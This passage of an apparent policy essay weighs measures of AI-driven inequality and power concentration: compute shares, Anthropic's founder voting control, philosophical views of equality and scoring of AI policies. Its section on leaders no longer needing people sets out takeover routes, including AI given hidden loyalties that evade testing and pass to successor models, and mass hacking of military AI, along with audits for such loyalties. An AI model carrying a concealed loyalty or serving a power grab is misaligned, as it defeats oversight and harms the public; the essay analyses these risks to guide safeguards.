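where sᵢ is the share of firm i. The index is 1 for a monopoly and approaches 0 as a market divides among many small firms. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

Suppose three companies own 30%, 20% and 20% of the world's compute, and thirty others own 1% each. Then

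H = 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 30 × 0.01² = 0.173

which is equivalent to about 5.8 equal-sized firms. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, so this market falls just short. If the three largest companies act together, however, they count as one company with 70%. The index rises to 0.493, equivalent to about two firms, even though no chip has changed hands.

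Based on Epoch AI's figures, the index for ownership of compute is between 0.12 and 0.14, provided no other owner is larger than Oracle. That is equivalent to seven or eight equal-sized owners and would count as only moderately concentrated. For the five developers in the table, the index is 0.22, equivalent to about four and a half equal-sized firms.

But those five developers together used only about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than two-fifths of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates were in operation. If the market includes all of that compute, the five add only 0.03 to the index. For questions of power, the analyst should define the market as whatever other people cannot do without. If the most capable models are much better than the rest, that market includes only the leading developers.

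The index also assumes that firms make their own decisions. The five largest owners are all American, and if an emergency order put their compute under one authority, the index for ownership would jump to at least 0.50. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario of this kind, in which the US government, fearing that China will overtake it, merges all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Market data would not reveal the risk of such an order in advance, because a government's legal authority over companies does not change their market shares.

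### Votes without shares

Voting rights measure control of a company more directly than assets do, and they can be almost entirely separate from ownership. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it said it would issue one special share to a company belonging to its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profit, and public shareholders divide the other 49.9% of the votes (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

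Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they hold about 240 million ordinary shares each. That is roughly 1.4% of the company per person, or 10% for all seven. After the gifts they would own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the votes. Their measured wealth would fall sharply, and wealth inequality would fall too if the money went to poor people, but their control over a leading AI company would not change.

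The Herfindahl index is misleading here. A holder with 50.1% of the votes contributes 0.251 to the index, so if many small shareholders held the rest, the company would appear to have about four equal holders. But the majority holder decides every ordinary vote. The Banzhaf index counts how often a voter can change the result by switching sides. On this measure, the founders' share has all the power and the public shareholders have none. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

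The founders' majority does not apply to every decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. The founders' special share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

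Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that carry a right to profits but almost no votes. They also supplied most of the company's compute in 2025, and Anthropic could hardly have operated without them. A measure of power that counted only votes would miss the influence this dependence gave them.

Share structures that give founders extra votes are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors may accept this because shares in technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable shares. Founder control can let a company put safety ahead of profit, but the same votes would let the founders abandon that aim.

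### Ratings of democracy and a proposed index

Democracy ratings such as V-Dem's cover what company data leave out, including whether citizens can remove their government and whether courts can restrain it. But these ratings assess governments, so if a freely elected government came to depend on one company's AI for policing, tax collection and policy advice, its rating might not change even though the company could influence all three.

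The ratings also describe the present better than future risks. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But a country's rating could stay high until AI made a coup there possible.

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would directly measure the power that groups have over one another. It covers technology companies, governments, academia and civil society, and treats each pair of groups separately. For a government's power over an AI company, the index would record the government's resources, such as its purchasing budget, and the means it uses, such as regulation. It would also record which of the company's actions the government can influence, by how much, and the burden on each side. If a company had a 30% chance of publishing its safety tests without a new law and a 90% chance with it, the law's effect on that action would be 60 percentage points.

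The index is still a design and has no data yet. Its designers want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys. They also warn that the different aspects of power may not be comparable, so the index may never produce a single number to compare with the Gini coefficient. They do not want the index to reach zero, because governments should have more power than companies to pass regulations.

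Until such data exist, policymakers will have to follow several indicators. A useful addition would be the number of people whose cooperation a leader would need to do something drastic.

### When leaders no longer need people

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Workers who object can strike, resign, tell a journalist or refuse an order. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken this check, because a small group with a large enough AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone else.

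Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, the chance that none exposed it would be 82%. Real people's choices aren't independent, because people watch what others do before they choose a side, and a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. But a plot is still easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it.

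Workers have influence over governments because they produce what governments tax. A healthy, educated population pays more tax, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to look after it. If AI companies paid most of the tax, rulers would have less reason to do so. Oil states are a partial precedent, because many of them need little tax from their citizens and few are democracies. Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions matter most if they are strong before the money arrives.

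Soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people, whereas military AI would obey whoever controlled it. 80,000 Hours describes three ways a small group could gain that control. Developers could openly train the systems to obey a head of state instead of the law, someone could give them a secret loyalty that testers failed to find, or an attacker could hack many of them at once. If AI systems help build their successors, one with a secret loyalty could also pass it on until a later version reached the armed forces.

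Officials can delay an unlawful instruction or make it public. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior civil servants, any of whom might turn against them, and that company leaders have similarly relied on boards and executives. With loyal AI systems, a leader could do without most of these people.

Power could also concentrate without anyone planning it, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. When a ministry replaces its caseworkers with cheaper AI, or a company replaces its middle managers, these people lose the influence they had through their jobs. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to gain by pleasing voters and more by pleasing AI companies. Voters might also find it harder to notice the change if they got their news and advice from AI systems that favoured their developers.

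This kind of concentration would be hard to reverse. Strikes and uprisings work by withholding labour or threatening force, and neither would have much effect if machines did the work and the fighting. Past dictatorships have often weakened when the dictator died, but a government run by AI could keep following a dead leader's wishes.

### Objections to the argument

People who do no paid work can still have political influence. Pensioners cannot strike, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. This is a good objection to the claim that political rights depend only on the value of people's labour. But votes count only if election officials, judges and police officers respect the result, and a leader with loyal AI could replace them. The objection is therefore weaker if people no longer run these institutions.

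Automation may also remain incomplete. If Albrecht is right that capital's share of income might settle at 60% or 70%, workers would still earn a substantial part of national income and could disrupt the economy by striking. Their influence would depend on which tasks still required people. A few thousand irreplaceable technicians might have more leverage than millions of workers whom AI could replace within a week.

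Power might stay dispersed because no company gets far ahead. In the compute estimates for 2025, the plausible ranges for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta overlap. Useful capabilities also spread to open-weight models. Bogaart and colleagues report a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But running such a model at large scale still requires chips from the same few suppliers. One company could also pull far ahead if AI took over AI research and that company's systems began improving themselves faster than anyone else's.

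Governments, generals, judges and rival billionaires also have a lot to lose, and they would resist a small group that tried to displace them. People who seek power might hesitate to use AI for a coup if they feared that the AI would turn on them. These deterrents make a sudden seizure of power less likely, but they offer little protection against gradual disempowerment, in which each step may benefit the people who take it.

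Another objection is that concentration could make the world safer. A single AI developer would have no rivals pressing it to neglect safety, a single dominant country would face no great-power war, and fewer people would be able to use AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts that these benefits are possible but argues that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could provide some of them without putting a few people in charge. The prospect of total control could also make the race for it more reckless. It remains uncertain which effect is larger.

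If power were concentrated, people would lose the ability to make rulers keep sharing wealth, and income data would not record that loss. Someone who cared only about material living standards might still not object, because AI could make everyone rich and rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to repress people.

### What this measure would put first

A policymaker who prioritised this measure would start with independent checks on both AI companies and governments. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use them, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. Companies should give trusted outsiders, such as legislators and auditors, access to capabilities too dangerous to release. Governments could also encourage companies to build data centres in several democracies, so that no single government controls them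 all.

Giving ministers more control over AI companies makes it harder for company executives to seize power but easier for ministers to do so. The supervisors of these companies should therefore answer to legislatures or courts as well as to the current government.

A recent American dispute illustrates the problem. Anthropic asked the government for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument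 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. A company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the government can punish the company or buy from another. But a company that could veto military decisions would itself have a dangerous amount of power. It would be better for elected legislators to set these limits in law.

The next step would be to audit models for hidden loyalties. Auditors could repeatedly give a model the same purchasing decision with the suppliers' names swapped and check whether it favours its maker. This would catch a constant bias but could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in special circumstances. If one request in a million triggers it, an auditor who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of finding it. Auditors therefore also need access to the training data and to records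 of who changed the model. Strict security inside AI companies would make it harder to insert a hidden loyalty.

Antitrust law could slow the growth of the largest companies. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the Herfindahl index by 2ab, so in the example of three large compute owners, a merger between those with 30% and 20% would raise it from 0.173 to 0.293. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals after an industry crash, as in the American railway busts, unless regulators act first. Regulators could also stop cloud companies from cutting off AI developers that compete with them. But antitrust law does not restrain governments, and a larger number of competing developers might take more risks with safety.

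Limits on military and police use of AI protect against the most direct route to seizing power. Governments could require AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them, and require officials from separate institutions to approve any use of force inside the country. Governments could also buy AI systems from several developers, so that one compromised model could not control a whole army. They could keep enough people in command and enforcement roles that a mass refusal by those people would still stop an unlawful order.

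Limits on military automation are hard to maintain because a government that expects its rivals to automate their forces will want to do the same. Limits on domestic use are easier to defend, since requiring a court's approval to deploy armed AI systems at home would do little to weaken an army in a war abroad.

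## Whose inequality counts: the ethical arguments

The choice among the four measures depends partly on who has a right to object when AI makes some people much richer than others, a moral question that cannot be answered with income data. Suppose the United States collected $100 billion a year from AI companies. If it shared the money among its roughly 340 million residents, each would get about $290, less than 1% of average income. If it shared the money among the world's 820 million poorest people instead, each would get about $120, more than a tenth of what they live on. The money would do far more good abroad, but many philosophers think a government owes its own residents a kind of equality that it does not owe to foreigners.

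### Fellow citizens

Most of the modern debate goes back to *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would accept economic inequality only if it benefited the worst-off group. Rawls called this rule the difference principle and applied it only within a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that he thought the principle governs a society's main institutions, which distribute the benefits of cooperation, and that no comparable institutions exist between countries.

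Thomas Nagel defends this limit in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its residents to obey its laws on property, contracts and taxes, and it makes those laws in their name, so they are in a sense responsible for them. Nagel concludes that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, for example between the owner of an AI company and the person who cleans its offices. No world government makes laws in everyone's name, so nobody owes a cleaner in Nigeria a justification for the inequality between her and an owner in another country. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) summarises his view as holding that human rights apply to everyone, but economic and social rights apply only within states. Nagel accepts a duty to keep foreigners from starving, but he thinks it comes from ordinary humanity rather than justice.

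This position, which philosophers call statism, puts within-country inequality first. Under statism, if nobody abroad were in desperate need, only Americans would have a claim of justice on the $100 billion. Others, such as David Miller, reach a similar conclusion by arguing that nations are valuable communities whose members have special duties to one another. National statistics fit that version less well because they follow state borders, and a Scottish or Kurdish nationalist might want to measure inequality within a different group.

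Nagel's argument seems to have the awkward consequence that a regime ruling by force alone, without claiming to act for its people, owes them less equality than a democracy owes its citizens, although they have more to complain about. Nagel could answer that nearly every government claims to act for its people and expects loyalty as well as obedience.

A more serious objection is that states also coerce foreigners. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point to the World Trade Organization, whose rules poor countries have to accept to keep their access to markets. Arash Abizadeh points to border guards, who use force against people with no vote on immigration law. AI could add new cases, since a country whose hospitals and tax offices depended on American models would have to accept American conditions on their use.

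Statists reply that different kinds of coercion may call for different remedies. Examples include a law that makes citizens buy health insurance, a guard who turns back a migrant and a secret operation that topples a government. This is a good reason to doubt that foreign control over AI would give everyone in the world a claim to equal incomes. But a country under such control might still have a claim to more than emergency aid, such as fair and secure terms of access to AI.

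### Equal standing among states

Rawls set out his own view of relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Its eight principles include duties to respect other peoples' independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help societies that are too poor or badly governed to sustain decent institutions. The difference principle is not among them. The help may consist more of expertise than of money, and the duty to provide it ends once every society has decent institutions, however large the income gap between rich and poor countries.

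Rawls objected to gaps between countries only when they damaged relations between them, for example by leaving a poor country too weak to negotiate treaties as an equal. This concern favours comparing countries, and a state's standing depends on its total income, what it can buy at world prices and which foreign supplies it can do without. The closest match is therefore Anand and Segal's "concept zero", a less common measure that compares total national incomes at market exchange rates.

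The usual population-weighted measure has a weaker moral basis. It counts people rather than states, but it assigns each person their country's average income, which they may never receive. Anyone concerned with people would want to use their actual incomes, and there would be no reason to weight by population if states were what mattered. The measure is still useful as a substitute where data on individual incomes are poor.

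Rawls asked so little of rich countries because he thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and that others should respect its decisions about saving, education and population. Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls extended this respect to some undemocratic societies, where many people had no say in those decisions. AI could also undermine Rawls's first reason, because two countries with equally good institutions could end up with very different incomes if one had the leading AI companies and the other had to pay them.

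### People regardless of borders

Cosmopolitans, who deny that borders have basic moral importance, think Rawls should have applied his principle to the whole world. Thomas Pogge argues that nationality is as accidental as race, sex or social class at birth, so a theory under which those accidents should not determine people's prospects should treat nationality the same way. Charles Beitz argues that trade and investment already make the world a single scheme of cooperation, and that duties of justice extend as far as that cooperation.

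Milanovic divided the populations of about 120 countries into hundredths by income and found that a country's average income alone accounts for more than half of the variation in income among these 12,000 groups. About 97% of people live in the country where they were born, so this effect is mostly an accident of birth. In 2005 the poorest 5% of Danes had higher incomes, on average, than the richest 5% of Ugandans. Most societies tax inheritances or provide free schools to limit the advantages of being born into a rich family, but hardly anyone questions the advantages of being born in a rich country.

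Brian Barry doubted that trade creates duties of this kind. Prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons, and the spice trade linked Europe with Asia, but nobody thinks this made the partners members of one society. The AI industry involves much closer cooperation, because its chips, data centres and training data come from firms and workers in many countries. The Kenyans who labelled data for AI models have a stronger claim on the industry's profits than prehistoric traders had on the people they traded with. But an argument from cooperation leaves out people who take no part in it, such as a farmer in Chad who has never been online, whereas Pogge's argument includes them.

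Peter Singer relies on neither argument. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he argues that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and save the child, even if it muddies their clothes. He concludes that people should prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, and that distance makes no difference. His argument favors giving to the poor because a dollar prevents more suffering in a poor household than in a rich one, not because he objects to inequality as such.

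Singer, Pogge and Beitz would all judge policy by its effects on individuals everywhere, but their arguments do not commit them to using the global Gini. Suppose AI raised the incomes of the world's richest 1% by 50% and those of the poorest fifth by 5%, with no change for anyone else. The global Gini would rise. Singer would welcome the change, and so would Pogge and Beitz unless some other arrangement could have done more for the poorest.

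### Freedom from domination

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarian philosophers had lost sight of what equality is for. She criticizes luck egalitarianism, the view that justice means compensating people for undeserved bad luck. Arneson (1999) describes the ideal luck egalitarian society as one in which people's prospects differ only because of their own choices or faults.

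Anderson objects that a government following luck egalitarianism would have to judge whether each misfortune was the person's own fault. Officials might compensate a translator who trained in 2010, before anyone could foresee how well AI would translate, but refuse one who trained in 2024. She finds such judgments intrusive, and thinks it disrespectful to help people on the grounds that their talents are inferior. Under her alternative, democratic equality, both translators would receive what they needed to take part in society as equals, because they are citizens. Democratic equality aims to end oppression, which people impose on one another, rather than to correct bad luck.

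Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, even without using it, so a slave is dominated even by a kind master. A hospital is in a comparable position if it depends on a service that an AI company can withdraw at will, however reliable the service has been. Pettit would put such power under the control of laws, courts and elections, so that nobody has to rely on the holder's kindness.

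Both views support measuring power, though income still matters because a worker with no savings cannot easily leave a bad employer. Measures of concentration capture only part of what Anderson and Pettit care about. If a million small firms each used AI to watch their staff minute by minute, many workers would lose freedom while the Herfindahl index stayed close to zero.

### The value judgement inside every index

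The formula for measuring inequality contains a moral judgement of its own. The British economist Anthony Atkinson made this explicit in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970) with an index in which the user has to state the judgement as a number:

A = 1 − yₑ / μ, where yₑ = [(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here μ is mean income, N is the number of people and yᵢ is the income of person i. If everyone had income yₑ, the result would be as good overall as the actual distribution. The parameter ε expresses aversion to inequality. An extra dollar for someone with income y counts in proportion to 1/y^ε, so a dollar for someone with an income of $10 counts twice as much as a dollar for someone with $40 when ε is 0.5, and 16 times as much when ε is 2.

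Suppose two AI policies would each leave three people with an average income of 40. Under the first, two people keep good jobs and the third loses theirs. Under the second, one person owns the AI and pays the other two a modest dividend.

| | First policy (10, 55, 55) | Second policy (18, 18, 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent income yₑ, ε = 0.5 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
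| Equivalent income yₑ, ε = 2 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The second policy is more unequal at low aversion, because of its rich owner, but the first is more unequal at high aversion, because of the person left on 10. The incomes are the same in both calculations, so the ranking reverses only because the value judgement changes.

Other indices also contain such judgements, but less visibly. The Gini is lower for the first policy, at 0.25 against 0.37. Using the mean log deviation (MLD) amounts to setting ε at 1, where the Atkinson index equals 1 − e^(−MLD). The global MLD of 0.71 in 2018 therefore corresponds to an Atkinson index of 0.51. At that level of aversion to inequality, the world would have been as well off with about half its income if that income had been shared equally.

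### Levelling down and priority

Some philosophers think that inequality is the wrong thing to worry about, whichever index measures it. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) sets out the best-known argument, the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be good in at least one way, however it comes about. A disaster that blinded everyone who could see would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind, but nobody would be better off, and many people cannot believe that the change would be good in any way.

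AI could produce milder versions of this case, such as a pay cut for well-off Indian programmers that lowered the global Gini.

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. Likewise, the poor have an urgent claim because of how little they have, and it would be just as urgent if nobody were rich.

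Atkinson's method can serve this view if policymakers track yₑ instead of the index. Suppose the owner's income in the second policy rises from 84 to 120 and the other two stay at 18. With ε at 2, the inequality index rises from 0.39 to 0.52. But yₑ also rises, from 24.4 to 25.1, because one person has gained and nobody has lost. The gain in yₑ is small because the recipient was already rich.

Most egalitarians can reply that they value other things besides equality, and so agree that blinding the sighted would be terrible overall. Parfit notes that equality can still affect their overall judgments. A moderate egalitarian can prefer a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100, because the added inequality harms nobody, but still prefer everyone at 100 to a world with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the unequal world has a higher total. Parfit (2012)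 later argued that this reply is not enough, because a theory can be implausible about which facts make an outcome better or worse even when its overall verdicts are sensible.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin challenges the assumption behind the levelling down objection that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. He argues that it seems bad for the cruellest murderers to live better than the kindest people, even if this is worse for nobody. He also borrows Ingmar Persson's argument that the Priority View conflicts with the spirit of that assumption. On the Priority View, giving ten units of well-being to a poor person improves the world more than giving ten to a rich person, although both people benefit equally. Its supporters therefore cannot consistently insist that only benefits and harms to individuals count.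 Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but he thinks it is much worse overall.

Another reply is to object to unjust treatment rather than inequality itself. On what Parfit calls the deontic view, inequality is wrong only when someone has acted wrongly in producing or keeping it, so nobody has to welcome a disaster that makes people equal. But this view leaves out inequality that involves no wrongdoing. Parfit imagines two populations on either side of the Atlantic before anyone has crossed it, one with well-being of 200 and the other with 100. A deontic egalitarian cannot say that this is worse than everyone having 140, because nobody has done wrong. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can say so, and so can a supporter of the Priority View, for whom the poorer group's gain of 40 may outweigh the richer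 group's loss of 60.

This choice affects the scope of the measure. If inequality is bad in itself, there is no obvious reason to stop at a border, and Parfit notes that the concern would extend even to people in past centuries. Deontic views often cover only members of one community, which favours measuring inequality within countries.

Parfit thinks the Levelling Down Objection has great force but is not decisive, and this seems right. The objection makes little difference to policies that move money from rich to poor, which all these philosophers can support, but it matters for a policy such as blocking an AI product that would enrich its owners and leave everyone else as they were. A supporter of the Priority View would see no reason to block it unless the owners' wealth gave them harmful power over others. Taking away that power would not be levelling down, because the people subject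 to it would gain.

### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally whether some had more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If each got four, all would die, but unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt also thought that comparing themselves with others distracts people from working out what they need.

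A policymaker who agreed would count the people below a threshold and ignore the global Gini and top shares. But any sharp threshold would treat similar people very differently, because a person just below it may be hardly worse off than a person just above it. What counts as enough can also depend on what others have. If employers came to expect every applicant to use an expensive AI assistant, someone without one might no longer have enough to find work, even on the same income.

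Frankfurt accepted that inequality can have bad effects and denied only that it is bad in itself. Deveaux (2017) thinks this understates the problem. She cites a warning from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that rising inequality threatens growth and limits social mobility. A government that waited until people fell below the threshold might act too late to prevent these harms.

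### Should power come first?

One argument for ranking power above all the income measures is that a government can narrow an income gap later through taxes, as long as voters, courts or rivals can still make it act. If a small group becomes impossible to remove, that group decides whether to correct anything. Keeping power contestable therefore preserves the chance to correct other mistakes, including a bad choice of income measure.

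Rawls ranked political liberties above economic gains within a society, but he made an exception for very poor societies. He later added that meeting people's basic needs might have to come first, because people need food and schooling to use their rights.

History supports both the ranking and the exception. India has avoided major famine as an independent democracy, whereas China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people under a government its citizens could not remove. But ordinary poverty was also very deadly. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated that India's death rate in the mid-1980s, about 12 per thousand people compared with China's 7, meant 3.9 million additional deaths in India each year. At that rate, the additional deaths equalled the toll of China's famine every eight years. Indian voters could remove their government throughout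 this period, but no later reform could reverse those deaths.

Being able to remove a government does not guarantee that income gaps will be repaired in rich countries either. Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese competition could vote, yet many were still out of work almost two decades later. The argument from reversibility therefore supports only a limited claim, that people may be unable to repair income gaps if they can't remove their government.

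The argument also covers fewer cases than its supporters might suggest, because it applies only to entrenched power. An AI company's temporary lead, or an overbearing minister whom voters can remove, does not justify delaying efforts to reduce poverty.

The benefits of safeguards are also hard to measure. Suppose $10 billion could either save a million lives through basic health care or fund safeguards that lower the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Lowering that chance by 0.1 percentage points would spare 8.2 million people, on average, from living under one, not counting later generations, while lowering it by 0.01 points would spare 820,000. No existing data could distinguish between these two effects, and people disagree about how losing political freedom compares with losing one's life. Governments could also use an unmeasurable danger as an excuse to postpone help for the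 poor indefinitely.

The two aims conflict less often than this example suggests. Many safeguards, such as requiring a court's approval before police use armed AI, cost little. Lifting people out of poverty also makes them harder to dominate, unless their income depends on the goodwill of whoever provides it.

Saving lives would conflict with limiting a company's power if one company offered to run a poor country's health system with AI, saving many lives quickly, in return for control over medical records and supplies. If the government refused, people would die who could have been saved. Accepting a contract that it could never end would give the company lasting power over patients who had not chosen it. A short contract, with the records in public hands and a second supplier ready, would save most of those lives and let the government change its decision later.

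## How the same AI policies score on each measure

Five policies for advanced AI improve some measures of inequality and worsen others. They are export controls on AI chips, the release of open-weight models, a merger of the leading developers into a single project, a slowdown in work on the most capable models, and government subsidies for compute. Economists have estimated few of these effects directly, so the scores combine partial evidence with reasoning about who gains and loses.

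### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

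The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS (2026) guidance from May had already confirmed that restrictions on sales to Chinese companies depend on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia cannot avoid them.

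The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips. If the exemption leads to more foreign ownership, more of the profit will leave Malaysia, and its national income will suffer more than its GDP.

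The controls help American AI developers, whose Chinese rivals have less compute, and perhaps Chinese chip makers, which face less competition at home. They hurt Nvidia, Chinese AI developers and data-centre owners in the five countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and says that banks have paused loans for related projects.

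The effect on between-country inequality depends on which countries lose access. If average income in country k falls by 1%, the between-country part of the mean log deviation (MLD) changes by about

0.01 × pₖ × (1 − μₖ/μ)

where pₖ is the country's share of world population, μₖ its average income and μ the world average. In 2018 China had about 18% of the world's people and an average income of 92% of the world average, so a 1% loss there would have raised the index by only 0.00014. The same loss in an equally large country with a third of the world average would have raised it by 0.0012, more than eight times as much. Controls on China alone therefore barely change between-country or global individual inequality, and controls that reach poorer countries raise both. The effect within countries could go either way, because slower automation in China might protect some workers' pay while slowing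 the growth of everyone's income.

By most measures, the controls concentrate power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of scientists that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and all other countries 10%. The Herfindahl index for countries is therefore about 0.59. If the controls moved five percentage points of this computing power from China to the United States, the index would rise to about 0.65.

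This sign would flip if China would have gained a decisive lead without the controls, because a one-party state would then have controlled the most capable AI. It could also flip slowly if the controls helped Chinese firms build chips good enough to weaken the dominance of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, in the rest of the world.

Evidence on how well the controls work is mixed. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is roughly a million chips, about as many as Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The researchers work for a firm that sells its supply-chain data, and they rely partly on a gap between Taiwanese and Chinese trade statistics, and that gap includes ordinary servers. But even half that number of chips would mean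 the controls had leaked badly before the new rule.

### Release of open-weight models

In 2026 governments mostly let developers decide whether to release a model's weights or keep them private and sell access. The United States created an export category for model weights in January 2025, and the November rule abolished it.

Users in poorer countries are among those who gain most from open release. The UN panel points out that they can keep sensitive data at home, adapt a model to local conditions and go on using it even if its developer objects. The Kenyan firm paid an American company $100 to produce $300 more. If it switched to an open-weight model that cost $30 to run on rented hardware, Kenya would keep $270 instead of $200. Open models also limit how far companies can raise prices later. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are charging little now to grow quickly.

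Open-weight models take sales from developers of private models and leave the public with less protection against misuse. According to the UN panel, a company that keeps its weights private is best able to prevent misuse, though even it can't yet do so adequately. Once a company publishes its weights, it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because users can remove the safeguards.

Open release probably lowers both between-country and global individual inequality slightly. Within countries, it reduces the profits of AI companies, which go to very few people, but also makes replacing workers cheaper. The net effect may depend on national institutions. The UN panel contrasts the drop in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with research from Denmark that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

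Releasing open models makes power less concentrated among developers, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. The UN panel cites evidence that small open models can become as persuasive as the leading private ones with more training. Both an opposition party and a government that already controls the television stations could use such a model.

The main danger is that an open model could let a small group cause very large-scale damage. The panel notes that poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to defend themselves, so a wave of attacks could do them more harm than cheap AI had done them good. GLM 5.3's working attacks on the Firefox browser show that this concern is realistic. A developer cannot recall an open model after discovering such a danger. The evidence of benefits consists mostly of individual applications, such as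 forecasting crop yields and reading medical images, and economists have little basis for estimating the effect on national incomes.

### A single frontier project

Some proposals would merge the leading AI developers into one national or international project. In 2026 competing companies still do most AI development. The UN panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions in all other countries 13. The panel suggests that coalitions may have to pool their data, money, compute, energy and talent, and that the UN secretary-general's proposed Global Fund on AI could help finance this. Such a coalition would aim to give its members their own project alongside the others.

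A national project would favour the government that ran it and its chosen suppliers. Other countries would have fewer sellers to choose from, and the shareholders of the merged companies might not receive a fair price. Between-country inequality would probably rise if the project kept its best models at home. Inequality within the host country could fall if the state owned the project and shared the profits widely, but it would change much less if the old shareholders kept the profits.

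Merging the five leading developers into one would make power far more concentrated, raising their Herfindahl index from 0.22 to 1. Possible safety gains are a reason to accept the added concentration, but they don't reduce it.

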